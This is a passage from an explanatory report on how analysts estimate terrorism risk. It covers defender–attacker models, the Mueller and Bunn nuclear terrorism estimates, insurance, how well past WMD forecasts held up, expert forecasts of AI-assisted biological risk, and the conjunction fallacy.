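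If the attackers know no more than the defender, they will choose B. The defender should then concentrate on B, which saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), compared with 480,000 from splitting the money.

Now suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, in which case they use it and succeed. In the other 40 per cent of cases they try A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Defending only B still saves 540,000 expected lives. Splitting the money saves 0.6 × 800,000 from attack B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 from attack A, or 576,000 in all. The table gives the expected deaths that remain.

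| Defence | Attackers cannot test B | Attackers can test B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| B only | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss when the defender does not know what the attackers can find out. Here that means splitting the money, which has a worst-case loss of 144,000 rather than 180,000. This rule is cautious, but it can lead to a higher expected loss. A defender who was willing to put a probability on the attackers' ability to test B would split the money only if that probability was above 62.5 per cent, because below that, defending B alone has the lower expected loss.

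The answer also depends on the attackers' aims. If they wanted to kill as many people as possible, they would avoid a heavily defended B and attempt A, which has an expected toll of 300,000 deaths. Splitting the defences would cut that toll to 120,000, so it would be the better choice even if the attackers could not test anything.

Brown and Cox add that letting attackers learn more can reduce the threat, because the attackers may discover that neither attack would work and give up. If they could test both A and B, the chance that they would attack would fall from 100 to 72 per cent. But every attack they launched would succeed, so the chance of a successful attack would also be 72 per cent, the same as when they could test only B and higher than the 60 per cent when they could test neither.

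Records of past attacks can mislead the defender in a similar way. Brown and Cox use a hypothetical record of about 2,100 attacks by elite and ordinary attackers, divided into two types that are also called A and B.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

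Type B works better for both groups, and type A has a higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. (Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.) A defender who sees only the totals will wrongly conclude that type A is the weak point. If the defender strengthens protection against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

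### The dispute over the formula

Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the formula and event trees in 2010. They called expected loss "a useful first-order indicator" of the risk. They also argued that estimating a terrorist's choice is not fundamentally different from estimating an engineering failure, because in both cases a probability expresses what the analyst currently knows. When Brown and Cox criticised this, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples with two attacks do not prove that the alternatives would work on real problems with thousands of targets.

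In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample, however small, disproves a general claim. They also argued that nobody had shown the formula produced better decisions than chance.

A small example can refute a general claim, as Brown and Cox say, but Ezell is right that it cannot show that another method works at scale. Brown had helped to develop the attacker–defender model in the council's review, so he was not a neutral judge of the alternatives. The two sides disagree less about probability than it seems, because Brown and Cox use probabilities themselves to reach the figure of 576,000 lives and accept that a decision tree can include what the attackers might learn. They object to asking experts for the probability of attack B directly, without working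 out what the attackers know, want and can do.

Later researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender models the attacker's choices. Unlike standard game theory, this method does not assume that both sides share the same knowledge of the situation, but the defender still has to estimate what the attacker knows and wants.

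### Mueller's twenty obstacles

The number of steps in a model can determine the estimate it produces. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mueller listed 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome to build and use a nuclear bomb, and argued from them that nuclear terrorism is extremely unlikely. The group would need, for example, to bribe insiders to steal uranium or plutonium, smuggle the material across borders, recruit skilled and loyal technicians, work in secret for months and move a device weighing a ton or more to its target.

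If a group had a 50 per cent chance at each obstacle, its chance of overcoming all 20 would be 0.5^20, or about 1 in a million. Mueller thought this too generous to the terrorists and preferred a chance of one in three at each, which gives about 1 in 3.5 billion.

| Chance at each of 20 steps | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in a million |
| 75% | 1 in 315 |
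| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

Nobody has good evidence for choosing between 50 and 90 per cent at a typical step, yet the choice changes the answer by a factor of more than 100,000. Dividing the plot into more steps also lowers the result unless the analyst raises the chance of success at each one, so keeping every step at 50 per cent will make any project look impossible if the list is long enough. An analyst who splits a step with a 50 per cent chance of success into two equal parts should give each part a chance of about 71 per cent.

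The steps may also depend on one another. A group with enough money, discipline and skill to steal the material is more likely than most to manage the rest. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 90 per cent chance of getting past each obstacle, while the others have a 10 per cent chance. The average at the first obstacle is 50 per cent, as in Mueller's calculation. But most groups that get past it are competent, so the average rises to 82 per cent at the second and 89 per cent at the third. The chance that a group of unknown quality gets past all 20 obstacles is 6 per cent, rather than 1 in a million. Even if only one group in 100 were competent, the chance would be about 1 in 800.

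Success at one step can also make later steps harder. A theft that guards notice would start an international search, and Mueller assumes security forces would probably be chasing the thieves as they moved the material. The correct figure for each step is the chance of success given everything before it, including the group's proven ability and the alarm it has raised.

Mueller also treats every failure as final. If a group could try each step twice, with a 50 per cent chance each time, its chance of passing each step would be 75 per cent and its chance of completing all 20 would be 1 in 315. With three tries per step, the chance of completing all 20 would be about 1 in 14. A group could plausibly retry machining a part or finding a supplier, but not a break-in that ends in arrest.

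Repeating a plot makes much less difference if its chance of success is tiny. At 1 in a million, an even chance of at least one success would take about 700,000 attempts. At 12 per cent, five attempts would almost be enough. Mueller's conclusion therefore holds even if there are many attempts, but not if the chance of success at each step is much higher than he assumed.

### Bunn's model

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard and a former White House adviser, reached a very different answer using a model with fewer steps. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) assumes that two groups worldwide are capable of nuclear terrorism and that each has a 30 per cent chance a year of seriously trying to obtain a weapon or the material for one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. The model allows for four routes to obtaining the weapon or material.

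| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with insiders' help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Adding the last column gives a 20 per cent chance that an attempt obtains a weapon or material. Bunn then assumed a 40 per cent chance that the group could turn it into a working bomb and a 70 per cent chance that it could deliver and detonate it:

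0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056, or 5.6 per cent per attempt

With 0.6 attempts a year, the annual probability is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4 per cent. Over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or 29 per cent. The published working has misprints, but the inputs do produce these results. Bunn said the match with the average in Lugar's poll was a coincidence. He presented the inputs as "one plausible estimate" and invited readers to try their own. Halving both the chance of success on every route and the chance of building a working bomb lowers the ten-year figure to 8 per cent.

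Downes and Hobbs write that estimates of nuclear terrorism range from 1 in 3 billion a year to more than 1 in 2. That range exaggerates the disagreement, because Mueller's low figure is per attempt and Bunn lists the highest estimates as forecasts for a decade. But even per attempt, Bunn's estimate of 5.6 per cent is about 59,000 times Mueller's higher estimate and nearly 200 million times his lower one.

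The number of steps explains much of the gap. Once an attempt has begun, Bunn's model has only three stages: obtaining the material, building the bomb and delivering it. Three equally difficult stages would give a 1 in a million chance of success only if the chance at each were about 1 per cent. Mueller gets the same result with a 50 per cent chance at each step because he counts 20 obstacles. If the chance at each of those obstacles were 87 per cent, the result would be Bunn's 5.6 per cent.

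Mueller and Bunn disagree less about the alternative routes. Mueller argues that a state would be very unlikely to give terrorists a bomb, because others might trace it back to the state or the terrorists might use it against the state itself. Bunn agrees, which is why that route adds so little to his total. They differ mainly over theft and over whether a small group could build a bomb. Mueller cites two senior physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory who thought that a group without state support could hardly build one. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study that concluded that a small group with a modest machine shop could possibly build one if it had the material.

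The historical record supports some of Bunn's inputs better than others. He counted three to six known attempts to obtain nuclear weapons or material in 15 years. Divided between two groups, that gives each a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year. He used 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts would lower the ten-year probability from 29 per cent to between 11 and 21 per cent.

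The success rates have less support. Governments had confirmed 18 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the thieves in the known cases had never come close to selling it to a real buyer. Bunn admits that his 20 per cent success rate for the black market may look too high, though he notes that competent smugglers might never get caught. Downes and Hobbs object that the evidence for this route comes from just two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and both failed.

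Bomb material has been stolen, but there is no confirmed case of terrorists obtaining it. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of bomb material for which the method is known. That supports Bunn's decision to treat insiders as the most productive route. The study also describes a 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, where an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences and reached the building that held the site's uranium. A new alarm system had been producing about ten times as many false alarms as before. The case shows that security can be much weaker in practice than on paper, although the protesters did not get inside the building and an attempted theft might still have failed.

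### Comparing options

In a study that Congress requested, the National Academies considered the policy relevance of an overall estimate, such as Bunn's 29 per cent, "unclear". There is little direct evidence on nuclear terrorism, and for parts of the problem analysts often have only information from experts. The National Academies saw more value in narrower questions, such as how likely a particular detector is to pick up radiation at a border crossing, which nuclear sites to inspect, or how much different investments would reduce the risk.

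Bunn's model shows that such comparisons are promising but easy to get wrong. One of his examples is a counterterrorism campaign that eliminates 20 per cent of the dangerous groups and makes the rest 40 per cent less likely to succeed. He calculates that it would cut the ten-year probability from 29 to 9.4 per cent. But he applies the 40 per cent reduction to the annual probability of 3.4 per cent, when it should apply to the 5.6 per cent chance of success per attempt. With that correction, the ten-year probability falls to about 15 per cent.

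His other main example is better security at nuclear sites, which halves the success rate of thefts, makes black-market purchases 40 per cent less likely to succeed and discourages a fifth of attempts. Together, these effects lower the ten-year probability to 14 per cent. The counterterrorism campaign looks clearly better in the published figures, but the two policies are almost equal after the correction.

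That comparison does not depend much on the overall level of risk. In the version of the model with a ten-year probability of 8 per cent, each policy still cuts the probability by about half, to around 4 per cent. An official who distrusts the 29 per cent estimate can therefore still learn from the comparison, if the assumed effects of each policy are realistic.

Those effects depend on how attackers respond. Bunn warns that better security might lead them to recruit more people and buy better weapons, but his model does not calculate that effect. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second part of the study, advises analysts to include such reactions and the links between events, and to publish their assumptions so others can check them. It found that American agencies use several methods to assess nuclear terrorism risk, including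 rankings, exercises and intelligence assessments. Homeland Security still uses event-based risk models for some requests, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is expanding its own models to include attackers' intentions and abilities.

### What insurance prices reveal

Insurers have to price terrorism risk, and they lose money if they price it too low. Their premiums reflect both a market estimate of that risk and the cost of holding enough capital to pay a very large claim.

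Suppose an insurer covers 50 buildings worth $200 million each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of being destroyed. The expected claims are $10 million a year. If the danger is fire and the buildings are far apart, the chance of losing three or more in one year is only about 1 in 50,000, so $400 million in capital would nearly always be enough. If the danger is a single attack that would destroy them all, the expected claims are the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion. If investors want an extra 4 per cent a year for risking that money, it would cost the insurer $400 million a year, or 40 times the expected claims. The buildings' owners would therefore pay far more for terrorism cover than for fire cover, although each building is equally likely to be destroyed in either case.

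In the United States, government support lowers the price of terrorism insurance. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the Treasury shares the largest losses. In 2019 Congress extended the programme to the end of 2027. An insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its annual premiums for the types of insurance covered, and the Treasury then pays 80 per cent of the rest. The programme applies only when total insured losses exceed $200 million, and it covers losses only up to $100 billion.

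An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $2 billion in losses would therefore pay $560 million, and the Treasury would pay $1.44 billion. The government charges nothing in advance for this protection, though it can recover some of its payment later through surcharges on policyholders. Premiums leave out much of the cost of a catastrophic attack, so a low premium is not evidence that such an attack is unlikely.

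Brown and Cox worry that the programme may also increase the danger. Owners who expect compensation have less reason to make their buildings and power lines harder to damage, which could leave terrorists with more attractive targets. The size of this effect would depend on how much owners would otherwise spend on protection.

Some insurers refuse to price the worst attacks. The investor Warren Buffett barred his companies from insuring against nuclear terrorism because he considered an attack virtually inevitable, according to NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University. The argument depends on an annual probability of 10 per cent, which gives a 99.5 per cent chance of at least one attack in 50 years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance over 50 years would be 39 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it would be 5 per cent.

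## How accurate have predictions of catastrophic attacks been?

Buffett gave no date for the nuclear attack he considered virtually inevitable. After 11 September, however, several prominent scientists, former officials and advisers to the US government predicted a nuclear or biological attack within a set number of years. Those periods have ended, so the predictions can be compared with what happened.

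### Forecasts with deadlines

The best-known forecast is Graham Allison's. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror* (2004), he wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be "more likely than not in the decade ahead" unless Washington quickly changed course. An article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center gives his deadline as 2014. He also bet several colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen by the end of that year, and he lost. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) recalled predicting an attack "somewhere in the world", which is easier to fulfil than a prediction about the United States alone. No nuclear terrorist attack happened in the United States or anywhere else by the 2014 deadline.

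Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb, told a congressional hearing in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was "maybe 20 percent per year". When a member of Congress asked him to repeat the number, he added that it "could be 10 percent", according to the transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007). Jeffrey Lewis, the nuclear policy researcher who wrote that post, thought the true figure was about a tenth of Garwin's.

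For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), Senator Lugar asked 132 specialists how likely a nuclear attack by a government or terrorists was in the next ten years, and 85 replied. Their average estimate was 29.2 per cent and their median was 20 per cent. They thought major biological and chemical attacks were about as likely, and an attack with a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, was more likely, at 40 per cent.

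Congress set up the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism. In *World at Risk* (2008), the commission judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". It considered only nuclear and biological weapons, and thought a biological attack more likely.

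| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Stated chance | Chance of no attack if the forecast was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorism in the US | 2014 | Over 50% | Under 50% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 (average) | Nuclear attack anywhere | 2015 | 29% | 71% |
| Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear explosion in an American or European city | None (2018 used here) | 20% a year | 9% |
| Commission, 2008 | Nuclear or biological terrorism anywhere | End of 2013 | Over 50% | Under 50% |
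| Allison, 2018 | Nuclear terrorism anywhere | End of 2024 | 51% or more | 49% or less |

None of these attacks happened. The commission's forecast came true only under the definition of a weapon of mass destruction in American criminal law, which includes ordinary bombs. After two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, prosecutors charged the survivor with using such a weapon, but the commission clearly meant something else by the term.

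Many other warnings were too vague to score. Mueller (2016), in *The 9/11 Anniversary*, collected 15 years of them. In 2003 John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the United Nations, saw a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years. He gave no numerical probability, and an attempt might never become public. George Tenet, the former CIA director, said in 2007 that al-Qaeda had probably sent a second or third wave of attackers into the United States at the time of the 11 September attacks. He admitted that he could not prove it and called it his "operational intuition".

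Mueller was looking for alarmism, so his list cannot show what share of all warnings failed. Estimating that share would require a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known.

### How much a miss proves

In 2018, Allison defended his forecast by comparing it to a coin with a 51 per cent chance of landing heads. Landing tails once is hardly evidence that the 51 per cent was wrong. He wrote that it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to show that his forecast was wrong. He is right that a single miss proves little, and the same applies to Clauset and Woodard's forecast for 2012–2021.

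But the analogy assumes that the coin's weight is known, which is the point in dispute. Someone who started in 2004 by treating every probability as equally likely would have estimated a 50 per cent chance of an attack in the first decade, 33 per cent after one decade without an attack and 25 per cent after two. Allison instead forecast 51 per cent or more for the next decade. He had reasons to think that the danger had changed, including North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia. Even so, a first miss should have made him less confident in his forecasting method, which he described in 2018 as his "gut".

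Garwin's forecast did much worse. Mueller and Stewart calculate that 20 per cent a year implies a 91 per cent chance of at least one explosion in the eleven years to 2018, which leaves a 9 per cent chance of none. If the true figure was 2 per cent a year, as Lewis's objection suggests, the chance of none was 80 per cent, or about nine times as high. By late 2026 there had been 19 years without an explosion, which was nearly 50 times as likely at 2 per cent a year as at 20 per cent. Garwin's fallback of 10 per cent a year is harder to reject. At that rate, the chance of 19 years without an explosion was 14 per cent, and Lewis's figure makes that outcome only five times as likely.

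When a predicted attack does not happen, that proves a forecast wrong only if the forecaster was certain it would. Four of Lugar's respondents put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100 per cent, and they were wrong. Their answers also account for five percentage points of the 29.2 per cent average, which is one reason to prefer the median.

In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) checked the whole survey against the record and concluded that the experts had predicted poorly. That seems harsh, because even Lugar's estimate of up to 70 per cent for the combined chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack in ten years left at least a 30 per cent chance of none. Purely as an illustration, Booker and her colleagues also calculated how much the years without a nuclear attack should have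 lowered the experts' ten-year estimate for one. It fell only from 29.2 to 23.2 per cent.

Their better criticism is that some answers may not have been real estimates. On the ten-year nuclear question, 16 per cent of respondents chose a figure between 50 and 59 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in each of the ranges on either side. Many probably answered 50 per cent, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. An average that includes such answers partly measures respondents' ignorance rather than their estimates of the danger.

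### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasting tournaments usually rate people with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Allison's forecast of 51 per cent scores 0.51², or 0.26. The survey's average scores 0.09, and a forecast of 1 per cent would have scored 0.0001. An attack would have reversed the order, giving Allison's forecast 0.24 and the 1 per cent forecast 0.98. As long as no attack happens, the lowest forecast always gets the best score, whether or not it was closest to the true probability.

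Averaging over many years does not help much. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year, and one attack happens in a century. A forecaster who said 1 per cent every year would have a total Brier score of 0.990. One who said 0.1 per cent would score almost the same, 0.998, despite having estimated a tenth of the true risk. A logarithmic score separates them better. It adds up the negative natural logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what happened each year, which gives totals of 5.6 and 7.0.

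Scoring people only on the attacks that happened is also misleading. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models' forecasts of events in simulated worlds, cites research showing that this rewards whoever overstated the probability. A pundit who warned of disaster every year would look accurate in the year it came. Scoring only the quiet years instead favors anyone who always says that nothing will happen. The benchmark avoids both problems because its questions are chosen before any outcome is drawn, but nobody can rerun the decade after 2004 to score predictions about it the same way.

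Earlier stages of an attack offer more evidence because they should happen more often than the attack itself. In Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism, each serious attempt has a 5.6 per cent chance of ending in an explosion, so an even chance of an explosion in a decade would require about 12 attempts. Each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a weapon or the material for one, so the chance that all 12 would fail to obtain either is only 7 per cent. No group has been confirmed to have obtained either, which is stronger evidence against a 50 per cent forecast than the absence of an explosion, because the forecast gave that absence an even chance. However, this argument relies on Bunn's success rates, which are based on little data, and a group might have obtained material without anyone finding out.

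### Several forecasts, one quiet period

The forecasts in the first four rows of the table covered overlapping years, so the same quiet period made all of them wrong. Multiplying the chances in those rows gives about 1.5 per cent, which would seem to discredit the forecasters as a group, but the calculation is invalid because the forecasts were not independent.

The forecasters also influenced one another. Allison answered Lugar's survey and sat on the commission. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had worked with Lugar to create a programme to secure Soviet weapons, also answered the survey, praised Allison's book and testified to the commission. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) later stressed that its assessment had been unanimous, but its nine members had heard the same witnesses and read the same reports, so their agreement did not amount to nine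 separate pieces of evidence. Because the forecasts were not independent, the four misses together are not much stronger evidence than Garwin's alone.

The same correlation weakens the original forecasts. In 2005 a reader could have found roughly the same warning from a best-selling author, several former officials and a survey of 85 experts, and might have taken their agreement as confirmation. Lugar had written that his survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but of the 119 documents Booker and her colleagues found that cited it, 105 used its results without seriously questioning them.

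Some forecasters also moved their deadlines. Nukes of Hazard (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes an article in which Allison again called an attack on the United States more likely than not "in the decade ahead". For a reader in 2007, that moved the deadline from 2014 to 2017. The deadline never arrives if a forecast always covers the next ten years, so it is fairer to judge the forecast by its first deadline.

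### Warnings meant to prevent what they predict

Allison and the commission both said an attack was likely unless governments acted, and both wanted governments to act. A warning of this kind will look like a false alarm if it succeeds in preventing an attack. Allison's book has one part called "Inevitable" and another called "Preventable". *Preventing the Unthinkable*, a review in The National Interest, remarks that the second title makes it clear he did not mean the first.

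According to Allison's 2018 article, governments removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries, closed or converted over 50 research reactors, and installed 1,300 radiation detectors at American ports. These measures may have prevented an attack. But in the same article, after taking all of them into account, he put the chance of an attack in the following decade at 51 per cent or more. He therefore cannot easily argue that they explain why the attack he had predicted earlier did not happen, unless new dangers had almost exactly offset them.

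The commission's condition is harder to assess because the commission never defined acting "decisively," so it could have reconciled its forecast with either outcome. A conditional forecast can be tested if the forecaster lists the necessary measures in advance and gives separate probabilities for the event with and without them.

Allison admitted that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy", and wrote that it hardly mattered whether the odds were 51 or 15 per cent, because the consequences would be devastating and prevention was cheap. This is a reasonable argument for cheap measures, but a poor reason to publish 51 per cent if the evidence supports 15, because other people will use the number to justify expensive ones.

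### Who gets the blame

Officials can expect an inquiry if they fail to warn of an attack, but their false alarms are usually forgotten. *World at Risk* describes an "all-too-familiar cycle in which disaster strikes and a commission is formed" to establish what the government should have known. Suppose an official expects a hundred times as much blame for a missed attack as for a false alarm. Warning is then safer for the official whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 per cent. The warning may be sincere, but the public can infer from it only that the official thinks the chance is higher than that.

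Experts outside government have incentives too. Booker and her colleagues quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued that a greater danger makes security experts more valuable, more prominent and easier to fund. They also quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who pointed out that the people most worried about national security are the most likely to specialise in it. Huemer's explanation works even if nobody exaggerates. It would also account for the experts' other errors. The median respondent to Lugar's survey, for example, expected four more countries to have nuclear weapons within ten years, but at most one, North Korea, acquired them.

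But people may also be tempted not to warn of a danger with a 1 per cent chance, because they will seem wrong 99 times out of 100. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, the commission's prediction attracted more criticism than its 15 recommendations. An official can avoid both temptations by stating the probability separately from the advice, for example by saying that an attack is unlikely but a particular precaution is still worth taking.

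### Attacks that officials did not expect

Officials have also underestimated threats. In a 2001 presentation to airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration mentioned suicide hijackings but said it had no sign that any group was planning one. In May 2005 Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre lowered the national threat level, and six weeks later four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Before October 2023, Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a major war.

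Mistaken reassurance can do far more harm than a mistaken warning, but these misses need to be judged as carefully as the false alarms. An attack does not disprove a forecast that gave it a 5 per cent chance, and none of these agencies published a probability. The lower British threat level was still "substantial".

The failed warnings in the table were about weapons that terrorists had never used on a large scale, while the unexpected attacks used aircraft, home-made bombs and guns. Officials may therefore have worried too much about exotic weapons and too little about new uses of familiar ones, but a handful of well-known cases is not enough to establish this.

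### Forecasts of AI-assisted biological attacks

Newer forecasts are about whether AI will help people cause an epidemic. Nobody is known to have done this, so there is as little evidence for a base rate as there was for nuclear terrorism. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again on the assumption that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had reached various levels of ability.

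| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. At 0.3 per cent a year, the expected loss is at least 300 deaths a year, and at 1.5 per cent it is at least 1,500. It would take nearly 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure over the higher one by 20 to 1, so observation will not soon show which is right.

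The assumptions are easier to check. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should then have risen to 1.5 per cent.

A second survey later that year did not show such a rise. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3 per cent. The results are not strictly comparable, because the groups were different and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. But they suggest that people find it hard to predict how much a piece of evidence will change their minds.

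The second group of forecasters also predicted the result of an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of those with only the internet would complete all three tasks, compared with 27 per cent of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least. Forecasters thus overestimated how much AI would help beginners with laboratory work, although they had underestimated how well it would do on a written test.

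After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This modest change seems right for a single trial of models that newer ones have since overtaken. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it.

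The range of the first answers shows the uncertainty better than the median does. The middle half ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. The researchers could not use a record of past attacks to narrow that range, so they tested the respondents' judgement with a question whose answer was known, the result of a laboratory experiment. The 15 people who predicted it most accurately gave a median risk of 0.18 per cent at first and 0.10 per cent afterwards. However, *ForecastBench-Sim* cites evidence that people who give accurate probabilities for ordinary questions do not necessarily do so for rare events, and predicting an experiment is very different from predicting an epidemic. The survey's "human-caused" outbreaks also include laboratory accidents, so the risk from terrorists alone must be lower than these figures.

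## Why do vivid attacks seem more likely than they are?

To estimate the chance of an attack that has never happened, analysts first have to imagine it. Psychologists have found that adding details to an imagined event can make people think it more likely, even though extra details can't make the event more likely. Most of the experiments were about floods, illnesses, insurance and electric shocks, so applying their results to terrorism takes some care.

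### Details that raise an estimate

In April 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some judged how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. Others judged how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The students gave the earthquake scenario the higher probability, even though it cannot be more likely, because any flood it caused would also count as a flood in North America.

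The rule they broke is that two things together can never be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Judging the combination more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the same pattern among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The table gives geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

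| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops 30% | Sharp rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely it is that both will happen. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland, and a 30 per cent chance that an invasion would end diplomatic relations. The chance of both would be 0.3 per cent, but a forecaster who had 30 per cent in mind would probably guess too high.

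The forecasters' answers are partly defensible because each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may also have learned of a possible cause of a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. If so, the lower estimate was the worse one.

That defence fails when people see both options together. In the best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and 85 per cent judged "bank teller and active feminist" more probable than "bank teller". In case some had taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman changed it to a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist. In another group, 57 per cent still rated the combination higher, as did 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

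Expertise in the subject did not help much either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung, or a similar condition, was to have them. In 91 per cent of direct comparisons, the doctors rated an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 doctors how they had read the question, and 60 had understood it as intended. A separate group of 24 doctors did not defend their mistakes when shown them.

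In another experiment, closer to the work of investigators, students read about a businessman who had once smuggled uranium and ranked possible police findings about him by likelihood. They thought it more likely that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. The motive made a better story, but it excluded murders committed for any other reason.

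Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show what is feasible, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. People can easily picture a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps, but it can also fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. A plot with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of Mueller's 20 obstacles would make a convincing story but would usually fail.

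People make far fewer of these mistakes when asked about numbers of cases instead of probabilities, for example how many men out of 100 are over 55 and have had a heart attack. Asking the question this way is harder for an attack without precedent, because there is no group of 100 cases to picture.

### Listing the ways an attack could happen

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, asked consumers about hypothetical insurance policies, including $100,000 of life insurance for a flight to London. According to Johnson (2004), in *Rediscovering Risk*, people would pay an average of $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism, but only $12.13 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

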